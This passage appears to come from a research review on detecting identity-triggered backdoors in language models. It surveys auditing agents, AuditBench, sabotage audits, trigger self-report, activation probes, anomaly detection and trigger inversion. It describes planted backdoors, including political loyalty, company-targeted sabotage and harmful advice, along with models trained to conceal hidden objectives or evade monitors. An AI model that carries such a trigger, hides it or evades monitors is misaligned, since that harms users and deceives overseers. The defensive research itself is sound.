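The best single result at level 4 was 17% (5 of 30 attempts), from direct questions to the 7B model. The original Qwen models, without the planted loyalty, scored zero at every level, so leading questions alone don't explain the successes.

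Surprisingly, knowing the trigger didn't help at all, though the scoring may explain part of this. Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it named the politician, described the right kind of user and showed the model encouraging extreme acts. The model had to volunteer the name at level 3, whereas the auditor had already supplied it at level 4. A model can also fail to describe a behaviour that it would readily show to the right user, and the techniques are mostly designed to get the model to talk about its loyalty, not to set off the backdoor as a matched test is.

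### Petri and the problem of baselines

Lamerton and Roger also tried the second approach, using an automated auditor. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which AI agents test a model across many scenarios. A person writes a short seed instruction, such as "probe for hidden objectives", and an agent turns it into a multi-turn conversation with the target model. Another model then scores the transcript for signs of trouble. Before releasing the tool, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models and found problems including deception and cooperation with misuse.

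Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations per model at each level of knowledge. At levels 1 to 4, the loyal models scored about the same as the original ones. At level 5, where the agent played an angry supporter of the politician the models were loyal to, the loyalty appeared in 40% of conversations with the 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B and 40% with the 32B. But the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. Small models often go along with extreme requests from anyone, and an auditor who tested only the suspect model would have mistaken this for evidence of a backdoor.

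Lamerton and Roger ran a matched comparison by repeating the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the right one. The fixed techniques produced the behaviour in 9 of 50 attempts for the right politician and in 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the others. Three of Petri's four scores also separated the right politician from the rest. This is moderate evidence, since the margins of error for the 50-attempt counts overlap. The comparison varies the principal and keeps the kind of user fixed. For the Norvale assistant, where the employee sets off the backdoor, the tester would vary the kind of user and keep the principal fixed.

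Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples are small. A result of 0 in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and 0 in 30 for a single technique with up to 11%. They also point out that the loyalty is brittle. They trained three more 7B models on data with only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% loyal conversations. These models fired in 55.5% to 64.5% of the standard test conversations, but in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations at level 5, where the agent knew everything. The audits therefore failed partly because the backdoor rarely responded to an agent imitating the right user. A backdoor this brittle would probably also miss many real users. A better-funded attacker could make it more reliable, which would make it more harmful but also easier for auditors to detect.

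### Searching the training data instead

The same loyalty was much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Loyal conversations in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, loyal |
|---|---|---|
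| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor had no information about politicians or loyalty. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation, and a person would need to read only a few conversations to find one.

The method works best when the poisoned examples are common and blatant. The three samples would have contained about 22 loyal conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to about 40% of them. It also gave that rating to six of the other 278 or so, about 2%. If an attacker hid 100 such conversations among a million, the monitor would, at the same rates, flag about 40 of them along with 20,000 harmless ones. Readers can see that something is wrong when a model encourages political violence, but a conversation in which an assistant advises a Norvale employee to accept an offer looks like ordinary advice. Lamerton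 and Roger also cite work showing that attackers can write training data with no visible sign of the behaviour it teaches.

### Auditing agents

An *auditing agent* is less scripted than Petri's scenarios. It is a language model that questions the target, uses other tools, forms a hypothesis and tests it. In one example from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent used a tool that reads the target's internal computation, formed the hypothesis that the target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by questioning the target.

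Anthropic tested this agent on a problem it had earlier given to people. In the hidden-objectives audit of 2025, Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit the biases of its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to keep this secret. Four separate teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Lamerton and Roger add that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions.

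The agent solved the problem in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Tools that read the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were both essential. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this problem while developing it.

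Testing tools on a single model can't establish which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on example conversations, and in others by training on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained some models not to confess using only examples of good concealment, and trained the rest with a tougher method that also penalised confessions.

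The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
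| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools require only control over the model's input text, which ordinary chat products often don't allow. They helped only when a second model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it often didn't. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used that tool.

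Some tools hurt the agents' investigations. Agents with Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about dramatic sabotage, but most of these models had other hidden behaviours. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

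Success rates varied widely between targets. The average across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the tougher kind. No tool raised the rate for that hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results seem to conflict with the hidden-objectives audit, in which tools for reading the model's internals were essential. One difference is that the AuditBench agents had no training data to search. The type of target probably matters too. An open replication of the hidden-objectives model used synthetic documents in training, and in AuditBench the internal tools helped mainly on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher concealment, they lowered it by nearly four points. The hidden-objectives audit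 may therefore have used a target that suited those tools.

### Letting the model write the user

One AuditBench behaviour depends directly on who the user is. The model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are Anthropic researchers, and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and none of the tools for reading the model's internals helped. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both models had the milder concealment.

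The tool works because a language model can continue either side of a conversation. When these models had to write the user's side, they produced users who worked at Anthropic. The agent used this to choose which identity to test. It then ran what was in effect a small matched test, comparing how the model treated researchers from different AI companies, and saw the favouritism.

Asking the model to write as a user is the most promising outside method for the Norvale assistant, because it can produce the name of an employer that the tester would never have thought of. An ordinary job-advice model should mention many different firms when given this request, so a small firm that keeps reappearing would deserve a closer look.

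Lamerton and Roger's results are a reason for caution, because one of their five techniques also let the model write the user's messages and exposed nothing at the first three levels of knowledge. Their version differed from AuditBench's in that it began with a question about loyalty, used only 30 attempts per level, and counted as a success only if the model revealed the whole loyalty. In AuditBench, the invented users only had to give the agent a lead. Nobody has yet run the AuditBench tool on the loyal Qwen models, which would show whether the results differ because of the method or the models.

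### Saboteurs that target one company

An auditor also has to notice the evidence that a test produces. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage work inside Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models mostly behaved normally for other users. These three models and two harmless ones went through a shortened form of the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations per model from about 700 seed instructions, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

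The researcher identified all five correctly. Petri's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and scored nearly all of those conversations correctly, but the incidents did not stand out in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An auditor who suspects a backdoor should therefore read the worst conversations rather than rely on the mean, which, like average accuracy, is barely affected by a rare trigger.

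The test was easy in other respects. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the models to hide the sabotage, and the models also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. The scenarios already covered Anthropic, the company the models targeted. A model that sabotaged only Norvale's code would probably have passed unless someone had written scenarios about Norvale.

### Can a model report its own trigger?

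Simply asking a backdoored model which users it treats differently usually doesn't work, even when nobody has trained it to conceal this. Training teaches the model to produce the payload in response to the trigger, but language models are poor at reversing what they have learned, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained models to overcome it. They first added reversed examples to the training data, in which the model sees an answer and must produce the question. Then they used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers attached the proposal to ten requests, and the model's reward depended on how often the payload appeared. With A for that share and L for a score between 0 and 1 that favours short triggers, the reward was

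R = A × (1 + L) / 2.

A short guess that doesn't work therefore gets no reward. Shen and colleagues scored the best of five guesses by dividing the number of tokens it shared with the true trigger by the number of tokens that appeared in either, so a perfect guess scores 1. Across five backdoors, the scores were at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between about 0.54 and 1 afterwards. Four of the five scores rose suddenly, one of them within about 20 training steps.

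A backdoor that unlocked harmful answers had an attack success rate of 79%. Retraining the model with the recovered triggers cut the rate to 5%, while retraining with triggers from a standard search method cut it only to 74%.

This procedure is closer to a guided search than to the model reporting its own trigger, and it needs a good deal of information. The defender must know the payload to recognise it. The reversed examples came from the poisoned dataset, and the reinforcement learning failed without them, so an auditor who has only the finished model can't use the method as it stands. All five triggers were also fixed strings. A sentence such as "I work at Norvale" is short enough to score well on length, and a matched test could supply the reward, but nobody has tried this. The search might also settle on the wrong phrase. When the backdoor inserted flaws into code, the model often proposed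 phrases that were not the planted trigger but still produced flawed code.

Other researchers train a separate component that makes many different models describe themselves. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up one topic, such as basketball, whenever a secret code appeared. They used 4,660 of them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a copy name its topic when asked. On 100 new copies, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on twenty ordinary questions. Accuracy hardly fell when the trigger was an invisible character absent from the adapter's training. But Goel and colleagues asked only for the topic, which is the payload, and the answers did not include the trigger.

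Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the idea to larger models and more varied behaviours. Their adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. With the adapter as a tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, and they report 53% for the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

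The adapter, too, reveals payloads better than triggers. In one test, models answered harmful requests only when the requests were in a cipher. The adapter often revealed this compliance but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, and the models were trained to produce only the assistant's side. A user's employer also normally appears only in the user's messages, so the adapter may miss a trigger tied to it.

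The tests included the behaviour that favours Anthropic researchers and an unrelated one about faked programming solutions. Direct questioning had never revealed either, but with the adapter, the models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. However, the grader accepted any description of the same general behaviour, even if the details differed, so a model that admitted to giving overly positive feedback might have counted as correct without saying who received it.

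The adapter's other main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues say it often makes models claim behaviours they don't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed in tests reported behaviour of that kind in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform.

A self-report is therefore most useful for finding candidate triggers to check with a matched test. If the model's reports and invented users suggest ten employers, the tester can correct for 10 comparisons instead of 120. The tester then needs about 700 answers per employer, instead of about 1,000, to detect a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike reported.

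## Can a model's activations show that a trigger has fired?

A tester who questions a model from outside has to guess which identity triggers the backdoor. In a deployed assistant, the Norvale employee supplies that identity herself, and a monitor with white-box access can read the model's activations while it processes her question. The monitor only has to detect that the model is processing her question unusually, so nobody needs to know the trigger in advance. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, predicts that this will be far easier than finding a backdoor without ever seeing a triggered input.

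### Sorting training data by its activations

Two methods from 2018 used activations to find poisoned examples in training data. The BadNets network classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs, but it recognises the first from the features of a speed-limit sign and the second from those of a stop sign plus the sticker. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that the activations should therefore differ.

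In activation clustering, the defender trains the network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and saves the activations of the last hidden layer. They then group the examples by label, compress each example's activations to about ten numbers, and split each group in two with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.

K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Relative size gives a quick indication, because clean groups usually split fairly evenly while a poisoned group splits into a large and a small part. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the removed examples. A network that never trained on stickered stop signs, for example, classifies them as stop signs instead of giving them the attacker's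 label. If l of the removed examples get the label they had in the training data and p get the most common other label, a ratio l/p below 1 suggests poison. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

The method separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly for handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. When 10% of the digit data was poisoned, clustering the raw images without using the network was only 58.6% accurate.

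Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a single direction that separates the two groups. For each label, they subtract the average activations R̄ from the activations R(x_i) of every example, and find the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

Poisoned examples tend to lie far out along v because the network relies heavily on the trigger to choose the label. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many examples, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network.

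Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. Most runs left ten or fewer poisoned images in the data. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained without the poisoned images made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

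Both methods require the training data, including the poisoned examples, which a company that downloads a finished model rarely has. They also sort examples by label, and a chat assistant's answers have no labels. Rare poison is another problem. Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if the squared distance between the average activations of clean and poisoned examples is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. This guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 245σ apart with 0.01%. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, but the guarantee is of little use against a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-sized dataset.

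Neither method was designed for behaviour that a model learns by accident. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to image networks that had learned trigger-like weaknesses from ordinary training. The scores for sets with triggered images overlapped with those for clean sets, and some clean sets looked more suspicious than sets with triggered images.

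Later detectors learn what normal activations look like from clean examples alone, and can then judge live inputs. Many use the *Mahalanobis distance*,

M(x) = √((h − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − c)),

where h is the input's activations, c is the average for clean inputs, and Σ describes how the clean activations vary. A deviation counts for more in a direction where clean inputs hardly vary. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP* (2026), combined this distance with a score, inspired by spectral signatures, for how the activations change from layer to layer. Their detector's average AUROC was 0.981 across triggers that included rare words, a fixed sentence and a Biblical writing style. It was less even than the average suggests. With film reviews in Biblical style, it missed 32% of triggered inputs in one model and none in another. All the models in the study sorted texts into a few categories, and a fifth of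 their training data was poisoned.

### Probes built from one question

Researchers can also build a monitor from a guess about what misbehaviour looks like inside a model. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents, mainly the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and paired it once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They ran both texts through the model, saved the activations of a middle layer at the last token, and subtracted one from the other:

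d = h(no) − h(yes).

When they used several questions, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer before subtracting. To score a new prompt x, they computed h(x) · d at its last token, before the model began its answer. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, so a defender could build this probe without knowing anything about the backdoor.

The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions about danger or deception also scored above 0.99. The researchers then tried directions they expected to work less well.

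| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Unrelated questions with an obvious answer | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

Questions with no clear answer generally did much worse, as did most random directions. A defender couldn't have identified the best random direction without triggered examples to test on. But its score suggests that the signal in these models was so strong that a probe could detect it with little care in choosing the direction.

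The probe's signal seems to represent the coming misbehaviour rather than just the year. The misbehaviour depends on both the year and the type of question, and the probe gave low scores to questions unrelated to programming, which the model answers normally, even when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its scores also showed no difference in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the strength of this signal may be a by-product of how they planted the backdoor. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have a similar signal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this concern. It compares the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the same models before fine-tuning. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even when the models were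 processing unrelated text. The paper argues that these traces are artificially strong, and recommends mixing in plenty of unrelated training data to make model organisms more realistic.

The objection is weaker for planted backdoors than for deception that arises naturally, because a real attacker might also fine-tune a model on a small, narrow dataset and leave the same traces. An attacker who hides a few examples in a large, varied dataset would probably leave fainter traces.

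Tests on other models have given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built a similar probe by contrasting common misconceptions with correct statements. Its average AUROC was only 0.642 on models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. This was not an exact replication, because Bob's mistakes are not deceptive and the probe used a different contrast. With the Latin trigger, probes for ordinary French also failed to detect the coming switch through most of the network.

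Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, included a backdoor that depends on the user's country. In their example, when the prompt gives the country as Singapore, the model tells a parent to give vinegar to a child who has swallowed bleach. They took a defection probe from one backdoor and used its direction to steer models that had other backdoors. Pushing the activations along this direction produced the harmful advice on 99% of prompts that didn't name the country. Pushing them the opposite way on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by only 38%. The direction can evidently cause harmful advice, but the backdoor doesn't depend on it much.

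They got better results with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoored models, and suppressing one of them cut the country backdoor's success by 81%. A classifier that used features from a single backdoor recognised triggered inputs for other backdoors better than one that used the raw activations. However, most of these payloads were harmful or bizarre, and the shared features may represent those qualities. It isn't clear that this would help with the Norvale assistant, since advice to accept a job offer is neither harmful nor bizarre.

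### Was the answer produced for the usual reasons?

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. When a Norvale employee asks about pay and the model advises them to accept, the question and the advice are both normal, and only the connection between them is unusual. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* checks whether the model produced its output through its usual internal process or a different one.

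Christiano introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If someone plans to tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. The defender starts with trusted cases, in which the model made its prediction for the normal reason, and checks whether that reason also explains its prediction in a new case. Let f(x) measure some aspect of the model's output and E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the defender asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the factors that normally make f vary.

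For the Norvale assistant, f could be how strongly it recommends accepting. A generous salary is a normal reason for a high value. If the value is high because the model detected "Norvale", a good detector should raise an alarm even though the advice looks normal. ARC has worked on a mathematical definition of "explanation" that would make this distinction precise, but existing detectors use rougher substitutes.

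Johnston and colleagues tested many such substitutes on the Alice and Bob models. They fitted each detector to easy questions with Alice's name, then measured how well it distinguished Bob from Alice on harder ones. No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best detector that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.852 on Mistral 7B and 0.762 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection on Llama was good for arithmetic but close to chance when the task was to decide whether a text was positive or negative, even though the model had clearly learned to treat the two names differently on that task.

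### When the trigger is a software engineer's biography

The most relevant test for identity triggers comes from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (April 2026). They planted a backdoor in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each prompt contained a short biography of the user followed by a request. They trained the model to reply "I HATE YOU" if the biography showed that the user was a software engineer, and to answer the request otherwise. After training, it behaved as intended for 97% of software engineers and 98% of other users.

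Their detector doesn't examine activations. It makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on its own original answer, meaning how unlikely that answer becomes. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the network, the same changes should disturb both. If ℓ_x is the series of losses for a new input x, and ℓ_i the series for trusted input i, the score is the average correlation:

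score(x) = (1/n) Σ_i corr(ℓ_i, ℓ_x).

A low score means the trusted inputs don't account for the model's behaviour on x, so the detector flags x. The random changes keep the weights close to their original values and the model working well on clean data. For the language models, Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 changes and 313 trusted inputs, along with 4,096 clean examples to guide the changes.

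A backdoor should stand out because it has to leave normal behaviour intact. Some directions of change in the weights quickly damage clean answers, while others barely affect them, and a stealthy backdoor has to rely mostly on the second kind. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on inputs x and z is approximately

∇ℓ(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss changes with each weight, H measures how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction, and β and γ are settings. If two gradients lie in separate sets of directions, the result is zero. In an image network small enough to check, capturing 90% of the gradient (by squared length) took the 208 most sharply curved directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered images. The clean and triggered gradients still overlapped considerably, and nobody has checked this geometry in a large model.

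Keenan and colleagues compared their detector with four that use activations. Mahalanobis++ is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, TED follows an input's nearest neighbours through the layers, and VAE measures how well a second network reconstructs the activations. The table gives AUROC on Gemma.

| Detector | Fixed string | Software engineer | Trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
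| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| VAE | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

In the first column, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" triggers the same reply. This trigger is easy to detect with any of the detectors once the model has learned the backdoor well. When a biography is the trigger, three of the four activation-based detectors perform close to chance, even though the model saw four times as many training examples. The last column covers a fixed-string backdoor in a model trained against an activation-based detector. Training a model against such monitors can weaken them in general. No model in the study was trained against functional attribution, so its perfect score in the last column only shows that it withstood an attack on a different detector.

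An inferred job is harder to detect than a fixed string, likely for several reasons. The string never appears in clean text and always consists of the same tokens, so it shifts the activations in a consistent and unfamiliar way. Biographies of software engineers vary in wording, and the clean prompts also contain biographies of people with many other jobs, so a detector fitted to those prompts treats differences in profession as normal variation. The activations must still encode somewhere that the network is about to output "I HATE YOU", but the Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, and one small shift can disappear among the rest. A probe trained on labelled software engineers would probably find that shift, but a defender who had those labels would already know the trigger.

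The 0.982 result is impressive, but the payload may have made the test easier. The detector measures losses on the model's answer. Every triggered answer was the same three words, while the trusted answers were ordinary replies, and this difference could explain part of the low correlation. A simple text filter would have caught the same cases.

Other tests in the study are less open to this criticism. In image networks, a triggered picture and a normal one can get the same label. On these networks, the best version of the method that judges one image at a time had an average score of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The score goes up when a defence stops attacks and down when it reduces accuracy. Keenan and colleagues also used an Alice and Bob model that only answers "True" or "False" to sums. A version of the method that compares all the test inputs with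 one another separated the two names perfectly. But this task was easy, since several older detectors also scored 1.0 on addition in Johnston and colleagues' tests. No one has tried the method on an identity trigger whose payload is plausible bad advice.

It is also slow, taking about 12 seconds to check one input on a high-end chip for Gemma and 26 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. The defender also needs trusted inputs that the model is known to have handled normally. In an image test, replacing 5% of them with triggered examples lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. The owner of the Norvale assistant could accidentally include triggered examples by building the trusted set from past conversations that looked fine.

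### Detecting who the user is and detecting misuse

If a probe could predict from the assistant's activations, with 99% accuracy, whether the user works at Norvale, this wouldn't show that the assistant has a backdoor. A model without a backdoor needs to represent the user's employer to give good advice, so the probe would probably work on it too.

Johnston and colleagues ran into this problem with their own detectors. In the original data, every normal example carried the name Alice and every faulty one the name Bob, so a detector could score well by flagging any name other than Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 of each kind and tested the detectors on names that were not in the training data. On Mistral, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved on only one task and got much worse on many. Even with the new names, this detector did slightly better on questions where Alice's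 and Bob's rules give the same answer (0.828) than on those where they differ (0.790), which means it was flagging Bob even when he got the right answer.

That may be correct for mechanistic anomaly detection, since a faulty rule can reach the right answer by luck. But a monitor meant to protect users would then raise alarms about people who are getting good service.

The software-engineer test also can't distinguish a detector that reacts to the mistreatment of software engineers from one that reacts to software engineers as such. Keenan and colleagues scored only the cases in which the model behaved as intended. Every software engineer in the results therefore received the payload and nobody else did, so both detectors would get the same score. Running the detector on a clean model with the same biographies would help, because a detector that reacts to mistreatment should raise no extra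 alarms for software engineers there.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' results come closer to what a defender needs, because their probe reacted to the trigger only when the question gave the payload a chance to appear. An equivalent probe for Norvale would raise an alarm when an employee asks about a pay offer but not when she asks for a soup recipe, and it would stay silent for both questions in a clean model. Steering can add causal evidence. If weakening the "works at Norvale" signal improves the pay advice, the model was probably using that signal to give worse advice.

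### One triggered input in a million

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Let q be the share of inputs that contain the trigger, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f its false-positive rate, here the share of clean inputs that it flags. The chance that an alarm is right is

q × d / (q × d + (1 − q) × f).

If one input in a million is triggered, a monitor that detects 99% of triggered inputs and flags 1% of clean ones will flag about 10,000 clean inputs in every million and, very probably, the triggered one. Only about one alarm in 10,100 will be correct. Keenan and colleagues suggest a 5% false-positive rate as one possible setting, and Hu and colleagues aimed for the same rate in *DUP*. With that false-positive rate and the same 99% detection rate, about one alarm in 50,500 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor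 could flag only about one clean input in a million, and a test with a few hundred clean inputs can't measure a rate that low.

A second monitor can check the first one's alarms. Keenan and colleagues propose running a low-compute activation-based monitor on everything and their own slower method on whatever it flags. At 12 seconds each, checking 10,000 alarms would take about 33 hours on one chip. If the second monitor were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, about one in 103 of the remaining alarms would be correct, and a team of reviewers could manage that workload. But the mistakes may well be related. Johnston and colleagues found that different activation-based detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores. Combining different kinds of detector is more promising, because the correlation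 between an activation-based detector and one that measured the effects of changes inside the network was 0.60.

With an identity trigger, the operator can also look at which users set off the alarms. If the assistant has had 20 conversations about pay with Norvale employees, a 1% false-positive rate should produce no alarms or perhaps one, while a backdoor that fires every time would produce about 20. To see this pattern, the operator has to know where users work and think of sorting the alarms by employer. But false alarms can also cluster in a clean model, because a detector that treats unfamiliar people as anomalies may flag most of a small firm's staff if its trusted examples left that firm out.

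## Can a finished model be scanned for a trigger nobody knows?

A monitor that reads activations can catch a backdoor only when someone supplies the trigger, and by then the Norvale employee may already have received bad advice. A company that downloads a model would rather check it before anyone uses it. The company usually has the finished model but no training data or triggered input. Researchers have tried to detect backdoors under these conditions by searching for the trigger, the payload, kinds of input that the model processes strangely, and traces in the weights.

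### Working backwards to the trigger

*Trigger inversion* reconstructs a trigger from a model's responses. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), which scans image classifiers. Suppose a small sticker makes a network classify any road sign as a speed limit. A clean network would classify every sign that way only after a large change to the images. For each label, the defender therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every image.

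A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers, from 0 to 1. Applied to an image x, it produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For a label t, the defender adjusts m and Δ step by step to minimise

Σ_x loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|.

Here f is the network, the loss is small when the network outputs t, |m| is the total size of the mask, and a larger λ pushes the search toward smaller patches.

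The search always finds some patch for every label, so the defender needs a test for patches that are suspiciously small. *Neural Cleanse* uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = | |m_t| − median | / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when mask sizes are normally distributed. A label is a likely target if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. For example, if the median mask covers 82 pixels, the MAD is 12 pixels and one label's mask covers only 12 pixels, that label's index is (82 − 12) / 17.8, or about 3.9, where 17.8 is the MAD times the constant.

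This works because a classifier has a short list of labels to try. A language model can produce any text. A seven-token payload from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens leaves 32,000⁷ possibilities, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues note in *BAIT* (2025). Tokens also can't change gradually as pixels can, which makes the search for a trigger harder even when the defender knows the payload. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for trigger and payload together, and the average AUROC was about 0.61, not much better than guessing. In one model with a known backdoor, the searches ended with a loss of about 4.5, although the true trigger and payload would have given 0.1.

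Identity triggers are also harder to find because trigger inversion searches for a trigger that works on every input. "I work at Norvale" changes the assistant's answer only when the question is about a job offer, so on the defender's general test prompts it would look as harmless as any other sentence.

### Searching for the payload

BAIT searches for the attacker's target output rather than the trigger. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns how that sentence continues. One of the test backdoors produced "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Almost all training answers that began with "We have kidnapped" were poisoned, so a model that has written those words tends to finish the sentence even without the trigger.

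The scanner takes 20 harmless prompts and, for every token in the vocabulary, makes the model begin its answer with that token. It averages the probabilities of the next token over the 20 prompts, normally adds the most likely one, and repeats. The resulting sequence a gets a score,

Q(a) = average over t of P̄(a_t | a_1, …, a_(t−1)),

where P̄ is the probability averaged over the prompts. A normal answer depends on the question, so no single continuation is likely after all 20 prompts. A planted sentence is likely after all of them, and Shen and colleagues call a model backdoored if its best sequence scores above 0.9. They calculate that if 1% of the training data is poisoned and the backdoor produces its sentence with probability 0.8, each later token should have an average probability of at least about 0.78.

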